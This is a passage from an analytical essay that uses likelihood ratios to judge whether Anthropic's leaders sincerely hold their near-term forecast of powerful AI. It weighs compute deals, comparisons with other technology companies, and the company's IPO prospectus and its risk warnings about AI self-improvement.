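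Meta is a better comparison because it built mainly for its own use. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five to seven years or longer. He did not choose between these forecasts, but wanted to build early so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, Meta could use the computers for its existing business and build more slowly until it needed all of them. A month earlier he had said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought being late was the greater risk.

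Zuckerberg thus fully justified enormous purchases without committing to a date for advanced AI. Meta can afford to overspend more easily than Anthropic, because its advertising business would survive the mistake. Anthropic needs more confidence to take a comparable risk, but that confidence can be in sales of Claude rather than in its AI timeline.

OpenAI is the competitor most like Anthropic. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a later date than Anthropic's and a narrower achievement. The following month he said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and that he expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year. The commitments were about 70 times that revenue, compared with nearly 12 times for Anthropic, even though Anthropic's date was earlier.

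Much of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion total was less firm than the word "commitments" suggests. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the difference isn't simply an $800 billion cut, but even $600 billion was about 30 times OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have moved its 2028 goal when it lowered the figure. Its spending plans seem to depend more on what it can finance than on when it expects the technology to arrive.

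Microsoft also changed its data center plans without revising any forecast. Analysts at TD Cowen reported in early 2025 that it had dropped some leases, and many investors took this as a sign of weakening AI demand. Nadella later explained that Microsoft had held back partly to avoid filling too many buildings with a single generation of chips. Its capital spending then rose from $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $37.5 billion in the fourth.

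These companies are a biased sample because they attract attention by spending so much. Apple has plenty of money, offers no forecast of powerful AI, and made capital investments of only about $13 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so lack of belief may sometimes go with low spending. But Amazon, Microsoft and Meta show that a company can buy enormous amounts of compute with a vague timeline or none, so the likelihood ratio for Anthropic's purchases stays close to one.

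Anthropic still spends more relative to its revenue than the technology giants do. The $70.7 billion it owes in the year to September 2027 is 87% of its annualized revenue in October. For 2026, Meta planned to spend up to about 67% of its 2025 revenue, Alphabet about 46% and Amazon 28%. Anthropic's sales have just grown ninefold in ten months, so it has to order for a much larger business than it has now, which could account for the whole difference.

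### The charge of buying too little

Patel objected that someone who really expected a country of geniuses would buy far more compute. The compute Anthropic has ordered for late 2027 to 2030 would support about $234 billion of sales a year. If powerful AI arrived in early 2027 and brought Anthropic $1 trillion a year by 2029, an outcome its chief executive considers about as likely as not, the company would have less than a quarter of the compute it needed.

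Amodei's main answer is that the money would come later than the technology. In his example, reported by The Decoder, even if AI could invent a cure for every disease, companies would still have to complete the biological work, manufacture the drugs and get regulators to approve them, so payment could take years. Anthropic could order more compute during that time, though it would be competing with everyone else who had noticed the advance.

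Powerful AI might also earn much more from each chip. A model that designs a successful drug is worth more per hour than one that fixes software bugs. If each dollar of compute produced $8 of sales instead of $2, the same orders would support about $940 billion a year. Competition would push prices down, but perhaps not immediately.

The fears behind Amodei's call for a slowdown give him another reason to limit spending on compute. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has less reason to buy as much compute as possible if they think it could be catastrophic than if they look forward to the profits.

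These answers are enough to clear Amodei of bluffing, but they also make Anthropic's spending weak evidence that he believes his forecast. If a sincere believer might buy a lot of compute because powerful AI is valuable, or rather little because customers are slow to adopt it and the technology is dangerous, then almost any purchase fits the belief.

A contract whose terms depended on when powerful AI arrived would be more informative. Under an October 2025 agreement, for example, OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI. The date of AGI affected how much each company would receive, so the terms each accepted were evidence of when it expected AGI. If Anthropic had paid a supplier for the right to ten more gigawatts on the day a panel declared that powerful AI had arrived, the price would be better evidence of its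 leaders' beliefs than $900 billion of ordinary leases. Anthropic is not known to have signed a contract like this.

### The prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus deserves to be taken seriously for a different reason, which is that investors can sue a company over what it tells them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, they can recover losses caused by an important false statement or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

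In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a prospectus is false if the company doesn't really hold it, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can also mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A sentence in Anthropic's prospectus beginning "we believe powerful AI will arrive by early 2027" would therefore have been unusually good evidence that the company believed it.

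Nobody who has written about the filing appears to have found a date for powerful AI in it. Such a date would have been news, and Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, included none in his ten main points. The passage of the founders' letter to investors that Anthropic displays on its listing website gives no date either. It claims only that AI "could rapidly accelerate scientific innovation" if managed well.

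This omission is weak evidence that the leaders doubt the forecast, because a lawyer would advise any company to leave out a date it can't prove, however firmly its executives believe in it. But the omission does mean the forecast appears only in essays, interviews and a policy submission, where a mistake exposes Anthropic to far less legal risk.

The prospectus is also more cautious in tone than Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of aligning AI with human intentions as mostly mundane, and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. However, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning normal companies don't give. Huxiu counts nine risk factors about safety, six of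 which concern AI itself, including AI that acts on its own and AI that improves itself.

Anthropic is most specific about "closing the loop", its plan to use AI to build better AI, which Mowshowitz considers the core of its business. Leaders who thought self-improving AI was decades away would be unlikely to tell investors that the business depended on it. But the claim doesn't include a date, and closing the loop wouldn't by itself produce powerful AI as Amodei defines it, because an AI could be very good at designing the next model and still be unable to run a biology laboratory.

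The company's public statements on the subject became more urgent during 2026. In a June blog post reported by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Engineers were delivering about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark said that AI could not yet design and train its successors without human direction, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

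By early November Anthropic had also warned, as Rijo reported, that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for a dramatic acceleration of progress. Progress could speed up that much while people still directed the work, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expected to close the loop within weeks.

Companies often list remote dangers among their risk factors because investors are more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one, so most such warnings are poor evidence of what executives expect. The word "imminently" is more informative, because companies rarely specify so short a time in boilerplate and Anthropic added the word a week after the first public version. US courts have also found companies' warnings misleading when they described something that had already happened as merely possible, so if Anthropic's staff could see the threshold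 approaching, its lawyers had good reason to insist on saying so.

The warning could also have helped sell the shares, since investors might see a dramatic acceleration as a reason to buy. In a post quoted by *RSI Is the New AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found some navel-gazing and some marketing in what Anthropic says about self-improving AI, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

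Other passages give reason to doubt that Anthropic's leaders would know the date, even if they were sincere. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a warning that the company may not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". Another warning is that flaws in current models could pass into later ones and compound in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic's leaders have more information than outsiders, but by the company's own account they may not have enough to see a turning point as it happens.

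The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the document is accurate, so the legal risk does not mean the government vouches for the contents either.

### How far to move

The likelihood ratios below are rough judgments. "Sincerity" means that Anthropic's leaders really give the near date about even odds, and "accuracy" means that powerful AI arrives by spring 2027.

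| Evidence | Ratio for sincerity | Ratio for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compute deals of late 2025 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Much larger deals of 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 | About 1.0 |
| No date in the prospectus | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Warning of imminent acceleration | 1.3 to 2.0 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

The 2025 deals get a higher ratio than the 2026 deals because Anthropic signed them when it had much less revenue to fall back on. The warning gets the highest ratio because Anthropic made it under legal liability and because customer demand can't explain it. The warning is also slight evidence that the forecast is accurate, since staff who measure how fast their own models are improving have information that outsiders lack.

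The same few people were responsible for all of the evidence, so the pieces are not independent. If they were, the ratios would multiply to between 1.6 and 3.6 for sincerity and between 1.1 and 1.4 for accuracy. A range of 1.5 to 3 is more reasonable for sincerity. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the leaders mean what they say should raise that to between 60% and 75%, and someone who started at 80% should move to between 86% and 92%.

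Someone who gave powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving by spring 2027 should raise that estimate to between 22% and 26%. Nearly all of the increase comes from one word in a risk factor, and almost none from the $900 billion.
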